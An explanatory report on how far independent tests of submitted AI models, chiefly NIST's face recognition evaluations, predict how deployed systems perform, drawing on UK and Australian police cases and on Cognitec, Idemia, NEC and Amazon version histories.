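# Do third-party evaluations of submitted AI models predict how deployed systems behave?

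## What would it mean for a test to predict deployed behaviour?

In a third-party evaluation, someone other than the company that built an AI system tests it. Government agencies, universities and private firms run these tests on face recognition software and on the language models behind chatbots. Buyers and regulators rely on the results to judge how a product will behave once people use it. But the evaluator usually sees only what the developer submits, which may differ from what the developer or its customers later deploy.

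Essex Police, in the east of England, began scanning crowds with live face recognition in August 2024, using software from the Israeli firm Corsight. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026) records that during procurement the supplier gave the force 2022 test results from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as evidence that the software had little bias. Kent Police (2026) list the same results in their own assessment.

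For anyone to read off from those results how the cameras perform on an Essex high street, a good deal has to hold:

- The police have to be running the model that NIST tested, or one that behaves like it.
- They have to run it with the same settings, and for the same kind of search.
- The faces, cameras and light on the street have to resemble those in the test, and so does whatever officers do with an alert.
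- The result has to be typical of the model, and not the best of several tries.

According to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police discloses ‘incoherent’ facial recognition assessment*, the bias figure that Essex Police quoted came from one-to-one matching, in which software compares two photographs, but the force searches each passing face against a list. The force had also justified its alert threshold with tests of another company's algorithm. Corsight called the article misleading without specifying which facts were wrong, and the force said it had seen one false alert in 1.7 million scanned faces.

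### From the submitted version to the deployed system

The *submitted version* is the exact software or model that a developer gives to an outside evaluator. The *deployed system* is the model in use, together with its settings, the software around it, the data it receives and the people who act on its output. Even a flawless test of the submitted version covers only one component of the deployed system.

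The model may have changed between testing and use, which creates a *version gap*. The deployed version may be older or newer than the tested one. One developer's face recognition error rates have roughly halved every year since 2017, according to the US National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), but a police force gets that improvement only if it buys the new algorithm. Until then, its error rates will be higher than those in its supplier's latest test. In Essex, the gap may also have changed after the purchase. The force had stopped deployments over potential bias and sought a software update, a spokesperson said in Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*.

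The *configuration gap* is the difference between the settings used in a test and those used in deployment. For example, an office buys a spam filter that did well in strict mode, then switches it to lenient after staff complain about lost mail. The published score no longer applies, even though the filter is the same. With face recognition, the setting that matters most is usually the threshold, explained below. With a language model, it is the system prompt (standing instructions that an operator places ahead of the user's words), along with any output filters and tools such as web search.

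The *setting gap* is the difference between the inputs and conditions of the test and those met in use. For example, dictation software that did well on newsreaders may have to transcribe a driver with the window down. The National Academies report that the leading facial recognition algorithms of 2023, searching 12 million police mugshots, returned the right person 99.9 percent of the time. Those were mostly standardised photographs of people who cooperated with the photographer, and without such conditions accuracy "falls off sharply". *Evaluating Facial Recognition Technology* (Ho, Black and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes "domain shift", meaning differences in the data, from "institutional shift", meaning differences in how people use the software's output in their decisions. The setting gap includes both, but institutional shift is easier to overlook because no image collection contains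 it.

The *selection effect* can mislead even when the model, settings and surroundings all match. It is the bias that arises when the reported score is picked from several attempts. Suppose a developer has ten equally good versions of a model, each with a true score of 70, and the test adds random noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. Even if nobody cheats, the highest of the ten scores will be about 73 on average, and the 3 extra points will not appear in use because they come from noise.

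Withdrawing from a test has a similar effect. Blackburn, Bone and Phillips (2001), in *Evaluation Report*, describe the Face Recognition Vendor Test of 2000, a US government test of commercial products. Eight vendors signed up and five took part. One of the three that withdrew explained that the test was "too unconstrained for our currently released product" and that a better product was nearly ready. The published results therefore cover only vendors willing to be tested, and a reader who took them to represent all products then on sale would have been too optimistic by an unknown amount.

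### How a face search works, and how testers score it

A search starts with a *probe*, the face image that somebody wants to identify. Software finds the face, crops it and shrinks it, often to about 112 by 112 pixels, and a neural network turns the result into a list of numbers called a template. The system compares this template with those in a *reference database*, which for a police camera is the watchlist. Each comparison yields a *similarity score*. If a score exceeds the *threshold*, the system reports a possible match.

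The National Academies note that each developer uses its own scale, with some scores running from 0 to 1 and others from 2 to 3 or from 0 to 19,000. They therefore warn against reading a score of 0.6 as a 60 percent chance that two photographs show the same person. A threshold that suits one company's algorithm can't be used to set another's, so the borrowed threshold in the Essex assessment was a substantive mistake. In the 2026 version, Jennings gives the threshold as 55 on a scale of 1 to 100 and adds that any such setting is specific to the software.

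The error rates come from ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), part 1 of international standard 19795. The *true-positive identification rate* (TPIR) is the share of searches for an enrolled person (someone in the database) that return that person. The *false-negative identification rate* (FNIR) is the share of those searches that fail to return that person, so TPIR and FNIR add up to one. The *false-positive identification rate* (FPIR) is the share of searches for people who are not in the database that return somebody anyway.

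An example with ten searches shows how the rates change. Suppose ten people walk past a camera. Five are on the watchlist, and they score 0.91, 0.84, 0.77, 0.66 and 0.48 against their own stored photographs. The other five are not on the list, and their highest scores against anyone on it are 0.62, 0.51, 0.44, 0.39 and 0.30.

| Threshold | TPIR | FNIR | FPIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 5 of 5 (100%) | 0 of 5 (0%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
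| 0.60 | 4 of 5 (80%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.70 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 2 of 5 (40%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |

The model, the people and the photographs are identical in every row. A vendor could truthfully advertise either a 100 percent hit rate or a zero false alarm rate for this software, but the software can't achieve both at once. ISO/IEC therefore require testers to report the two kinds of error together, across the range of thresholds tested.

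The size of the database matters too, and this is where the one-to-one figure in the Essex case becomes a problem. Let FMR be the false match rate, the chance that two photographs of different people score above the threshold. If a search of N stored faces amounts to N separate comparisons, and every probe contains a usable face, then ISO/IEC give the approximation

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N.

With an FMR of one in 100,000, a watchlist of 1,000 people gives an FPIR of about 1 percent, and a watchlist of 10,000 gives about 9.5 percent. Patrick Grother, a NIST scientist, told Computer Weekly that some developers build their search in ways that don't follow this formula, so a buyer cannot simply convert a one-to-one score and needs a test of the search itself.

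Detectives often search without a threshold. The software returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, whether or not the person is in the database, and a human decides whether any of them match. The National Academies put the software's FPIR in such searches at 100 percent, while ISO/IEC consider the measure meaningless there. Either way, an FPIR published from a test with a threshold doesn't apply to these searches, and the relevant errors are those of the software and the reviewer combined.

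### Technology, scenario and operational evaluation

Biometric testers have long worried about these gaps. In *An Introduction to Evaluating Biometric Systems* (2000), Phillips, Martin and colleagues at NIST sorted tests into three kinds by how close they come to real use. The organisers of the 2000 vendor test adopted the scheme, and ISO/IEC 19795 now defines it.

A *technology evaluation* runs algorithms on stored data. Every participant gets the same images, and anyone who has them can repeat the test exactly. Phillips and colleagues insist that developers must not have seen the images before, because otherwise the test measures only how well they can tune a system to one collection. NIST's vendor tests of face recognition algorithms are mainly technology evaluations. This is the cheapest way to compare many products, but it leaves all three gaps open because it involves no real camera,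 operator or customer's threshold, and gives no assurance about which model the vendor will ship.

In a *scenario evaluation*, the tester sets up a complete system, including the camera, in a staged imitation of its use and recruits volunteers to walk through it. This narrows the configuration gap and part of the setting gap. But the volunteers know they are in a test, and they may be younger, more patient or in better light than the people who will pass the camera in deployment. Scenario evaluations are also expensive. Blackburn and colleagues ran only a limited version, an imitation of door access control, because a full one would have taken weeks per system and the vendors were covering their own expenses.

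An *operational evaluation* measures the system in use, at its real site and on the people who turn up there. This closes the version, configuration and setting gaps for that site and period, but the tester loses control and often can't establish who was there. Essex Police counted 350 positive alerts and four false ones among 2,586,230 faces, but nobody knows how many wanted people walked past without setting off an alert, so the counts give a false alarm rate but no FNIR. Testers can address this by sending volunteers from the watchlist through the crowd, though that makes the test partly staged again. The results also don't generalise well. Phillips and colleagues describe an operational test as one of system X at building Y, and a new building or a software update reopens the gaps.

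ISO/IEC describe the underlying tension as one between internal and external validity. Holding more factors fixed makes it more certain that a difference in scores comes from the algorithms, but it also makes the test less like the target application. No single test does well on both, so Phillips and colleagues intended the kinds of evaluation to be used in sequence. A buyer would use technology results to draw up a shortlist, run a scenario test on the shortlisted products, and try the winner on site before buying it. In practice, many buyers seem to stop before the on-site trial. In a companion standard, ISO/IEC (2007) classed the large majority of biometric tests as technology or scenario tests.

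### Level, ranking and bound

A test might predict the *level* of error in deployed systems, the *ranking* of those systems, or a *bound* that their errors will not exceed. ISO/IEC make a similar division when they list prediction, comparison and checking against a required standard as separate purposes of testing. Later sections compare each kind of prediction with the evidence.

Predicting the level means that a system with a 2 percent miss rate in the test has a miss rate of about 2 percent in use. Blackburn and colleagues thought that a technology evaluation could support this "to a reasonable extent" if readers chose the test images most like their own situation. They also warned that quoted results are "virtually useless" without the details of the test. Chance makes the level hard to predict when a test records few errors. Under an ISO/IEC rule of thumb, a tester needs at least 30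 errors to be 90 percent confident that the true rate lies within 30 percent of the observed one, and at least 11 to be equally confident that it lies within 50 percent. The four false alerts among two and a half million faces in Essex are too few for either level of precision.

Predicting how systems will rank is easier than predicting their error rates. Suppose system A misses 2 percent of faces in the test and system B misses 4 percent, but on the street they miss 20 and 30 percent. The test understated both rates by a factor of seven or more, but a buyer who used it to choose A still got the system that misses fewer faces. Technology evaluations are designed more for ranking. Phillips and colleagues want a test to be neither too hard nor too easy, so that it shows differences between systems. The scores therefore partly reflect how difficult the organisers chose to make the test. Rankings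 can still mislead when products suit different conditions, or when a vendor picks the measure. The Essex assessment repeated a supplier's claim that Corsight's algorithm had the lowest bias of any tested by NIST. Computer Weekly found that Corsight ranked 22nd on one of NIST's public measures, the ratio of false matches between the groups with the most and the fewest.

A regulator or a cautious police chief most often needs a bound, an assurance that the false alarm rate will stay below, say, one in 1,000. If the true error rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without an error is (1 − p)^n. Setting that to 5 percent gives p ≈ 3/n, so 300 independent searches without an error support a claim of 1 percent or less with 95 percent confidence. Supporting a claim of one in 100,000 takes 300,000 error-free searches.

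This calculation accounts only for sampling error. It assumes that the trials in the test are like those in use, and the gaps are the ways in which they may not be. A tester can partly compensate by making the test harder than real use. If the test photographs are worse than any taken on the street, the measured level will be far too pessimistic, but the bound may still hold, provided that the model and threshold don't change. The bound will not hold against people who are trying to defeat the system, since ISO/IEC exclude deliberate subversion from this kind of testing.

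## How does the US government test submitted face recognition algorithms?

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran the first US government tests of face recognition in the early 1990s. The only algorithm in the 1993 test wrongly rejected 79 of every 100 genuine matches, at a setting that let through one impostor in a thousand, as Jackson reports in *Industry faces up to NIST challenge for better biometrics* (2007). By 1997 the number of wrong rejections had fallen to 54 in every 100. NIST then took over, and the algorithms in its 2002 test wrongly rejected 20 in every 100 on average. Jackson counts that test as the first Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT), although the 2000 test already had the name.

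For more than a decade, NIST tested face recognition algorithms in separate rounds. NIST's *MBE-Still Report* covers a round in which seven companies and three universities took part, with images of nearly 4 million people. Sixteen organisations entered in 2013, when NIST found accuracy up to 30 percent better than in 2010. In 2017 NIST made its one-to-one test continuous, and it reissues its report, *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2017), as it tests new algorithms. Developers could now submit whenever they were ready, which NIST thought would suit their schedules better. NIST tested searches of large databases in one more separate round in 2018, with 127 prototypes from 39 companies and one university, and made that test continuous in autumn 2019. By March 2023 it had included 341 algorithms from 93 developers, according to *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a page by Neurotechnology, one of those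 developers.

NIST split the programme in the summer of 2023. Tests of who is in a picture became the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE). Tests of other tasks, such as estimating a person's age or judging the quality of a photograph, became the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation. The procedures for taking part did not change, according to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), a page the agency updated in April 2025.

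A continuous test lets a developer see its score, change its software and resubmit. Over several years, this may produce an algorithm that works better on NIST's photographs than on other people's. Testing in separate rounds mostly avoids this problem, and several of the continuous test's rules are meant to slow it.

### From signature to published score

A developer has to do well in NIST's one-to-one test before entering its search test, which compares one face against many ("1:N"). NIST (2019) already asked for high one-to-one accuracy, and in October 2026 it set a minimum for new participants, as Singal reports in *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* (2026). This requirement spares NIST from running weak software through searches of millions of faces. It probably also means that the algorithms with published results are better than those on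 the market as a whole.

Next, someone with authority to commit the organisation must sign NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) and post the paper original to NIST with business cards attached. NIST doesn't accept applications from Gmail addresses. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) add in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions* that the organisation must have "a non-trivial web presence". These requirements are probably worthwhile, because a developer that could enter under several invented names would get extra tries and could disown the bad ones.

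The developer then sends a compiled library, machine code that another program can run but people can't easily read. NIST's program calls it through a fixed interface, with one function to turn a photograph into a template and others to build the database and search it. The developer encrypts and signs the package, and NIST promises not to share it without permission. Without these protections, many companies would presumably not submit their best algorithms.

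Because of the common interface, every algorithm does the same job on the same kind of machine. The interface also leaves out most of the product. Grother and colleagues expect developers to separate their core code from access control software and graphical interfaces, and to make it run on Linux. By the time of NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), the one-to-one test no longer accepted algorithms that need a graphics processor, so a company whose product relies on one would have had to prepare a different build. The interface also requires the software to return a template for every photograph, even if it finds no face, which makes it harder to gain accuracy by skipping difficult pictures.

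NIST now validates the library. The developer has run the software on validation images and sent in the outputs, and NIST checks that its own run produces identical templates and similarity scores. This catches a damaged file or a faulty installation, which might otherwise be mistaken for a bad algorithm. Grother and colleagues say that the check has no other purpose and that the images need not resemble those in the real test. If the outputs differ, the developer may fix and resubmit the library or ask NIST to continue anyway. A version built specially for the test would pass, because both sets of outputs would come from that version.

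After validation, NIST times the software. If it is too slow or keeps crashing, NIST halts the evaluation and asks for a repaired version. The time limit prevents developers from using unlimited computing time to improve accuracy.

NIST runs the full evaluation on photographs it does not release. It supplies no training images and forbids the software to adapt to the images it processes. Without that ban, an algorithm could learn the peculiarities of NIST's mugshots during the test and do better on the rest. Grother and colleagues also argue that the ban matches deployment, because customers almost always use these algorithms "as is", without adapting them to their own data.

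The submitted library must not contact a server or open any other connection. If it were allowed to, it could send the photographs back to the developer, who could train on them, or pass the hard ones to a larger model or a person. If a library breaks this rule, NIST stops all tests of the developer's algorithms and deletes all reports on them.

A developer may submit one algorithm every four months. Grother and colleagues write that the limit is meant to slow down tuning to the test data and to save NIST computing time. Nobody outside NIST sees the images, but a developer that submits two variants and builds on the one with the better score has already started to fit its software to NIST's collection. The limit slows this process but doesn't stop it, and a company that has entered the search test at every opportunity since 2019 has had more than twenty tries.

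Finally, NIST publishes the results under the developer's name. A developer can withdraw without any public record only until NIST receives the software, so NIST publishes poor scores along with good ones. Software that is too slow to finish gets no score, but NIST may disclose that it failed. The limit on withdrawing solves most of the problem that the withdrawals caused in 2000, and it is stricter than the practice of some chatbot leaderboards, which have let developers test versions privately.

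Developers can still build any number of versions and send NIST the one that did best in their own tests. This doesn't inflate the score, because they choose the version using their own images and NIST then tests it on different photographs. However, the results page introduces some selection because its default table lists each developer's most accurate algorithm, according to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025). The 93 developers had submitted 341 algorithms, so each one listed was on average the best of between three and four. The listed algorithm may not be the developer's newest. In November 2024, the leader on mugshots was an algorithm that NEC had submitted the year before, according to Biometric Update's *New algorithms shuffle NIST 1:N facial recognition leaderboard*. A careful buyer would start with another table, which lists every algorithm,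 and look up the version number from the supplier's offer.

### Why prototypes can enter

Under clause 2.5 of the agreement, a submission "need not be used in a production system or be commercially available". It only has to be stable and follow NIST's test plan. A buyer therefore may not be able to purchase the top-ranked algorithm.

A research benchmark has good reasons to accept algorithms that are not on the market. NIST invites universities and research institutes, which often have no product to sell. Companies can learn more from a test while developing a product than after shipping it. If NIST admitted only products on the market, its results would lag behind the state of the art. It would also have to verify what each company was selling, which would require inspections as well as tests.

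Open submission does let newcomers in. Singal reports in *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality* (2026) that TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known American developer, climbed the search rankings in September 2026, soon after its debut in the one-to-one test. That result is useful to researchers, but a police force would need to know much more, starting with what the company sells.

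NIST doesn't present its tables as a buyer's guide. In the June 2026 talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) listed "! Certification" and "! Procurement" among the benchmarks' properties, where "!" is programmers' notation for "not". The agreement also requires developers who quote their results to say that these are not an endorsement by NIST. Still, a high rank helps sales, and agencies that can't test twenty products themselves will look at the rankings anyway.

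### What the best algorithms score

The best-known version of the search test uses a database of mugshots of 12 million people. According to Neurotechnology, the best algorithm in early 2023 had an FNIR of 0.12 percent at an FPIR of 0.3 percent, or about 12 misses per 10,000 searches for people in the database and 30 false alarms per 10,000 searches for people who aren't. The algorithm came from the French company Idemia, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. If a search amounts to 12 million separate comparisons, the false match rate is roughly one in 4 billion by the formula given earlier. In 2002, the average algorithm failed on one genuine match in five at a much easier task.

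NIST chooses the FPIR in such a result. It can set each algorithm's threshold to produce the same false alarm rate on NIST's own database, and then compare the misses. At an FPIR of 0.3 percent, the crowds that Essex Police scanned would have set off about 7,800 false alerts instead of four. This difference doesn't show that the Essex software is better than Idemia's, because a watchlist for a high street holds far fewer than 12 million people and the force set its own threshold.

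Quoted figures are easy to misread for the same reason. In July 2024 NEC had an FNIR of 0.15 percent at an FPIR of 0.1 percent, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). Idemia's FNIR was slightly lower the year before, but its algorithm was allowed three times as many false alarms, so the two numbers don't show which algorithm was better. ID Tech Wire also said that NEC's systems identified people correctly 99.85 percent of the time, which is true only of searches for people who are in the database.

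By August 2026, Idemia was ahead again. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), the division that sells to governments, announced that it ranked first in all the mugshot categories, including the one with 12 million people. It also reported over 40 percent fewer errors than its own 2025 submission in matching visa photographs against border photographs. The announcement gives no error rates, so it is evidence of progress but of little use for predicting what error rate to expect.

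The leading algorithms are also getting closer in accuracy, as Singal reports in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (2026), so small differences in rank are hard to interpret. If an algorithm has a true FNIR of 0.15 percent and a tester runs 100,000 searches, the expected number of misses is 150. Chance could easily move that number by 24 in either direction, giving a measured rate of about 0.13 to 0.17 percent. Comparisons between algorithms vary less by chance because all of them search for the same faces.

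Mistakes in the test data also matter once miss rates fall to about one in a thousand, because they account for some of the remaining misses. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) records that all the algorithms' miss rates fell when NIST removed images it had wrongly included. Mistakes in the data can also produce apparent false matches. Grother attributes some of those among the mugshots to people who appeared under two identities and whom the software had matched correctly.

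### NIST's own caveats

NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) attributes the low error rates to "mostly excellent" mugshots, taken with an attendant present, and cautions against expecting the same rates in other circumstances. The report also describes the algorithms as prototypes and notes that one version can miss about ten times as many people as another.

Even with good photographs, a search can rank the right person first but with a score too low to distinguish a true match from a false one. NIST found in 2019 that this often happens for at least 5 percent of images. A detective reviewing the list of candidates may still find the person, but a boarding gate that opens only for scores above a threshold will not identify them.

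In its report on the 2018 round, NIST excluded recognition in video, the accuracy of human examiners, and live systems in which people take part, such as automated border gates. It has since added a separate test for video. NIST's 2021 study of face recognition for boarding aircraft also did not focus on cameras, which Grother called "an influential variable." NIST (2021) outlined further tests that an airline or immigration authority could run with its own equipment.

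In his 2026 talk, Grother claims that face search will succeed "100% of the time" if certain conditions are met. The algorithm must be recent and among the leading ones, and the person must be in the database with a stored photograph that isn't too old. The image must be unmanipulated and fall within what he calls the "capture envelope", the range of pose, lighting, sharpness and other qualities in which the software works. Even then, twins and a few other complications can make the search fail. He warns that outside the envelope the software may also produce false matches, and one of his slides shows a 32-by-24-pixel face getting a high score against someone else's.

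How recent an algorithm is can matter more than it may seem. Grother compares two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Algorithms from 2024 and 2025 matched them strongly, while two from 2014 failed to.

NIST is most cautious about differences between groups of people, which is the part of its results that Essex Police relied on. It recommends using its table of false alarms by sex and region of birth to compare algorithms on its own database, and warns that the table does not provide "generalizable insight" into other databases. In an example that NIST annotates, searches for East Asian women raise false alarms about 200 times as often as searches for East European women. The database contained 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 East European women. If false alarms grow in proportion to the number of similar people on file, that difference accounts for a factor of a little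 over three, and the algorithm's greater difficulty in telling East Asian women apart accounts for most of the rest. A watchlist with a different mix of people would give a different ratio.

### What a score guarantees

A published score gives the error rate of one specific library, which NIST received on a known date, on a specific set of images. The developer did not choose the images and could not suppress the result. If NIST later finds a mistake, it can run the same library again. It is hard to think of better evidence of which algorithm is more accurate on photographs of this kind.

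No NIST rule connects the submitted library to anything a customer runs. The connection can be uncertain even between two of NIST's own tests. NIST tells readers of its search results that they can use the one-to-one test's figures for an algorithm's false matches, but only if the developer submitted the same underlying model to both tests. ROC, a developer in Denver, told a NIST conference in 2025 that one-to-one performance carries over to nearly every use, but its slides weaken that argument because they show far more variation among the ten leading algorithms in the search test than in the one-to-one test.

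In practice, matching a tested algorithm to a product depends on the developer's word. For example, Biometric Update's *Rank One says latest NIST test results show its consistent face biometrics* reports that the algorithm NIST tested was the one in version 1.22 of Rank One's software kit. NIST prints the developer's product names for its fingerprint test, but its *FRIFTE E1N Report Card Neurotechnology+0106* includes a notice that NIST has not verified them.

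A buyer could check such a statement much as NIST validates a submission, by running the tested library and the delivered product on the same photographs and comparing the templates. But the buyer would need the tested library, which NIST has promised not to release without the developer's written permission.

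## Is the tested algorithm the one in use?

UK police forces have been able to search for faces in the Police National Database since 2014. Officers compare a picture of a suspect, for example from a security camera, with more than 19 million custody photographs. Forces ran more than half a million searches between 2018 and 2024. The database got a new search algorithm in 2021, according to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

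The algorithm the police used came from Cognitec, a German company that regularly enters NIST's tests. Cognitec's latest NIST score was for a different algorithm, so it did not measure how well the police searches worked.

### Cognitec's versions

The police used FaceVACS-DBScan 5.5, which Cognitec released in 2020 and which contains an algorithm called B12. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that Cognitec then replaced the component that finds faces in a picture in an update called B14, and that by 2025 it was selling version 5.9, which contains B16. Cognitec's latest NIST submission, cognitec_007, is a different algorithm from all three. Elke Oberg, Cognitec's marketing manager, said the company develops A, B and C algorithms, which differ in speed, memory use and template size. She said cognitec_007 is a C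 algorithm and would be "somewhere in between B12 and B16" in accuracy and bias.

| Date | Algorithm | Where it ran |
|---|---|---|
| By 2019 | B12 | NIST's search test |
| 2020 | B12 | FaceVACS-DBScan 5.5, the version UK police used |
| September 2021 | cognitec_005 | NIST's search test |
| December 2023 | cognitec_007 (C series) | NIST's search test |
| 2025 | B16 | FaceVACS-DBScan 5.9 |

If Oberg is right, the score for cognitec_007 was too optimistic for the UK police and too pessimistic for anyone who bought version 5.9. She gave no figures, so neither the police nor those buyers could correct for the difference.

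Part of the difference probably comes from the face finder. Cognitec's *Independent Vendor Tests* attributes much of cognitec_007's improvement to better software for locating faces and their features, which reduced the number of photographs it failed to process. Version 5.5 still had the old face finder. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, later tested that version for the Home Office, the interior ministry. NPL's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports that the testers manually marked the eyes on 28 images whose results looked wrong, including some in which the software had not found the eyes.

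An older NIST result fits the police system better. According to Biometric Update's *Cognitec reports biometric identification success in NIST facial recognition testing*, Cognitec had submitted B12 itself and then built it into its products. Two Cognitec algorithms ranked in the twenties for mugshot searches in those results. But NIST lists submissions under its own labels, such as cognitec_3, so a police force would have to ask the company which label refers to B12. Cognitec also said it was still adjusting the balance between accuracy and speed in its products, so the B12 that police received may differ from the one NIST tested.

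The same label can refer to two different algorithms, because NIST numbers submissions to its one-to-one and search tests separately. Cognitec's one-to-one submission in December 2023 was called cognitec_005, but the search test already had a cognitec_005. Biometric Update's *Cognitec lauds combination of biometric accuracy and speed shown in NIST test* reports that the search algorithm found the right person in 98.5 percent of searches of 12 million mugshots in September 2021. A buyer who asks for the NIST result for "cognitec_005" could get the result for either algorithm.

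### How much the version matters

NIST's results for successive Cognitec submissions illustrate how much a few years of updates can change an algorithm's error rates. *FRTE Demographics* lists one-to-one false match rates for pairs of people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, with each threshold set so that the algorithm's overall rate is 3 in 100,000. Cognitec's rate was highest for West African women aged 65 and over. Biometric Update reports that this rate fell from 1.9 percent for a 2018 submission to 0.5 percent for one from 2024.

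Suppose a database holds 100 women from this group, and the software compares each probe with all of them separately. By the formula given earlier, a search for another woman from the group who is not in the database would raise a false alarm about 85 percent of the time with the 2018 algorithm and 39 percent with the 2024 one. A police force could get fewer false alarms from both by choosing a stricter threshold. NIST had received B12 by 2019, so the 2018 figure is probably the better guide to B12.

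Two apparently contradictory statements about Cognitec can both be true because they concern different versions of its algorithm. The company describes its December 2023 one-to-one submission as one of the least biased technologies available. NPL tested version 5.5, from 2020, and at one of the thresholds it examined found significantly more false positives among women than men and among Black and Asian people than white people. The two tests also differed in task, threshold and photographs, but even if these had matched, a good result for the 2023 algorithm would not have shown that the 2020 algorithm was unbiased.

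NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2020) found that algorithms from one developer usually differ less than algorithms from different developers, so a buyer who knows only the supplier's name can still learn something from the ranking. The exceptions are large, though. NEC's NEC-0 prepares templates much faster than its NEC-2 but misses twenty times as many people. A police force that relied on NEC-2's score for an upper limit on misses and then ran NEC-0 would exceed that limit many times over.

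### Why tested and deployed versions differ

The simplest reason a deployed algorithm may differ from the tested one is slow procurement. New South Wales Police in Australia licensed a Cognitec algorithm in 2011, never paid for support and declined repeated offers of updates, according to Biometric Update's *NSW Police face questions on use of facial recognition algorithm from 2011*. They first asked for a replacement system in 2021 and were still buying it in late 2024, according to Information Age's *NSW Police switch off Cognitec facial recognition* (2025). They switched off the Cognitec algorithm in February 2025.

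When a customer falls behind like this, the supplier's latest score almost always overstates the accuracy of the customer's system. Grother and colleagues found that by 2018 at least 30 developers had algorithms that beat the best one from late 2013, because the industry had switched to deep convolutional neural networks, software that learns to recognise patterns in images. An algorithm from 2011 predates that switch, so a modern score is a poor guide to its accuracy.

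Critics of the police faced the same problem. Abigail Boyd, a Greens member of the state parliament, cited NIST's results as evidence that Cognitec's software was biased. Information Age added that even the 2024 version misidentified West Africans almost seven times as often as Europeans, and that the 2011 version would have been much less accurate. The 2011 version very likely did have higher error rates, but the ratio between groups might have been higher or lower. For example, if an update cut false matches per 10,000 comparisons from 40 to 7 for one group and from 20 to 1 for another, both groups would be better off, but the ratio between them would rise from 2 to 7. No independent figures exist for how the 2011 algorithm performed on different groups.

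The tested algorithm may also differ from the one in use because customers need different trade-offs between accuracy and cost. If an algorithm stores each photograph as a 2-kilobyte template, 19 million photographs need 38 gigabytes of memory. With 500-byte templates, they need less than 10 gigabytes and fit on a much cheaper computer. A developer that wants a high rank has a reason to submit its most accurate version, while a customer with a large database has a reason to buy a faster one. In that case, the test score overstates the deployed system's accuracy. The score can also understate it, because NIST limits computing time and a customer with powerful hardware may run an algorithm that needs more time than NIST allows.

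Companies submit research prototypes to NIST before selling them, and may never sell them. When NIST publishes a prototype's score, the score is usually too high for the product the company is selling at the time. It may become accurate later if the company ships the same algorithm, as Cognitec did with B12, but it will remain too high if the company sells a slimmed-down version.

With cloud services, the deployed version is often newer than the tested one. Customers send photographs to the supplier's computers, and the supplier can replace the model at any time. Joy Buolamwini, a researcher who studies bias in facial analysis, published a critical test of Amazon's Rekognition service. According to Biometric Update's *Amazon finds zero false positives in Rekognition testing*, Amazon's Matt Wood replied that the company had launched a new version in November and that she had not tested it.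 He also objected that she had tested facial analysis, which Amazon treats as separate from face recognition.

Developers generally update a model to make it more accurate, so an old test score for a cloud service tends to understate its current accuracy. But an update can make results worse for some groups or kinds of photograph, and it can also shift the similarity scores. NIST notes that thresholds often depend on the version, so a customer who keeps the same threshold after an update may get more false alarms or miss more people.

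Amazon's Rekognition had no NIST score. The Washington Post reported that Amazon was selling the system to local police and federal investigators but did not submit it to NIST's 2019 study of demographic differences. Amazon said that Rekognition "can't be 'downloaded' for testing outside of AWS", its cloud platform, and that testing components in isolation would not replicate how customers used the service. Privacy SOS, a civil liberties blog, pointed out that 99 other developers, including Microsoft, had managed to package their algorithms for NIST.

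Amazon had a point about replication, because a library built for NIST would have been a frozen copy of one component, and Amazon could have changed the live service the next day. But the same is true of every supplier in NIST's tables, and a score for a frozen copy would have given police some basis for comparing Rekognition with its competitors. Without that score, police had to rely on Amazon's own tests and on outside studies whose relevance Amazon disputed.

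### When the versions match

Tested and deployed versions are easiest to match when the customer orders the test. NPL tested FaceVACS-DBScan 5.5 because that was the version in the Police National Database. The test used stored photographs, so it was still a technology evaluation, but the tested and deployed versions were the same. However, police chiefs did not learn of the bias NPL had found until September 2024, about three years after the database got its new algorithm.

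For the replacement, the Home Office arranged testing before deployment. It compared bidders' algorithms in its own test environment and chose one from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) then tested the version "selected for deployment", according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). NPL (2026) has also tested Apollo 4, a version of Corsight's live face recognition software. Because NPL names the version, a police force that uses Corsight can check whether the result applies to its own installation.

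Such a match lasts only until the next update. Idemia's 2026 submission to NIST was more accurate than its 2025 one. If the Home Office keeps the version that NPL tested, NPL's results will still apply, but Idemia's newest NIST scores will overstate the accuracy of the police's software. If it installs an update, the police will probably get better software, but they will need a new test to know how much better it is and for whom.

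Grother said in a November 2024 webinar that NIST was preparing a report on "traceability" to address the gap between the prototypes it tests and the algorithms in use, according to Biometric Update's *Iris biometric verification, palm prints tests and cheat sheets coming from NIST*. NIST does not appear to have published the report as of December 2026. It did add differences between demographic groups to its search results, which Grother had also said it would do. That was probably easier, because NIST already had the photographs and the algorithms, whereas tracing versions would require developers or their customers to disclose what they run.

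### Checking a version by its scores

A buyer who cannot obtain the tested library to compare templates could compare similarity scores instead. A given version of face recognition software normally gives the same score every time it compares the same two photographs. If the developer retrains the neural network or replaces the face finder, at least some scores change. These changes make it hard to reuse a threshold from one version in the next, but they also mean that a set of scores can help identify the version.

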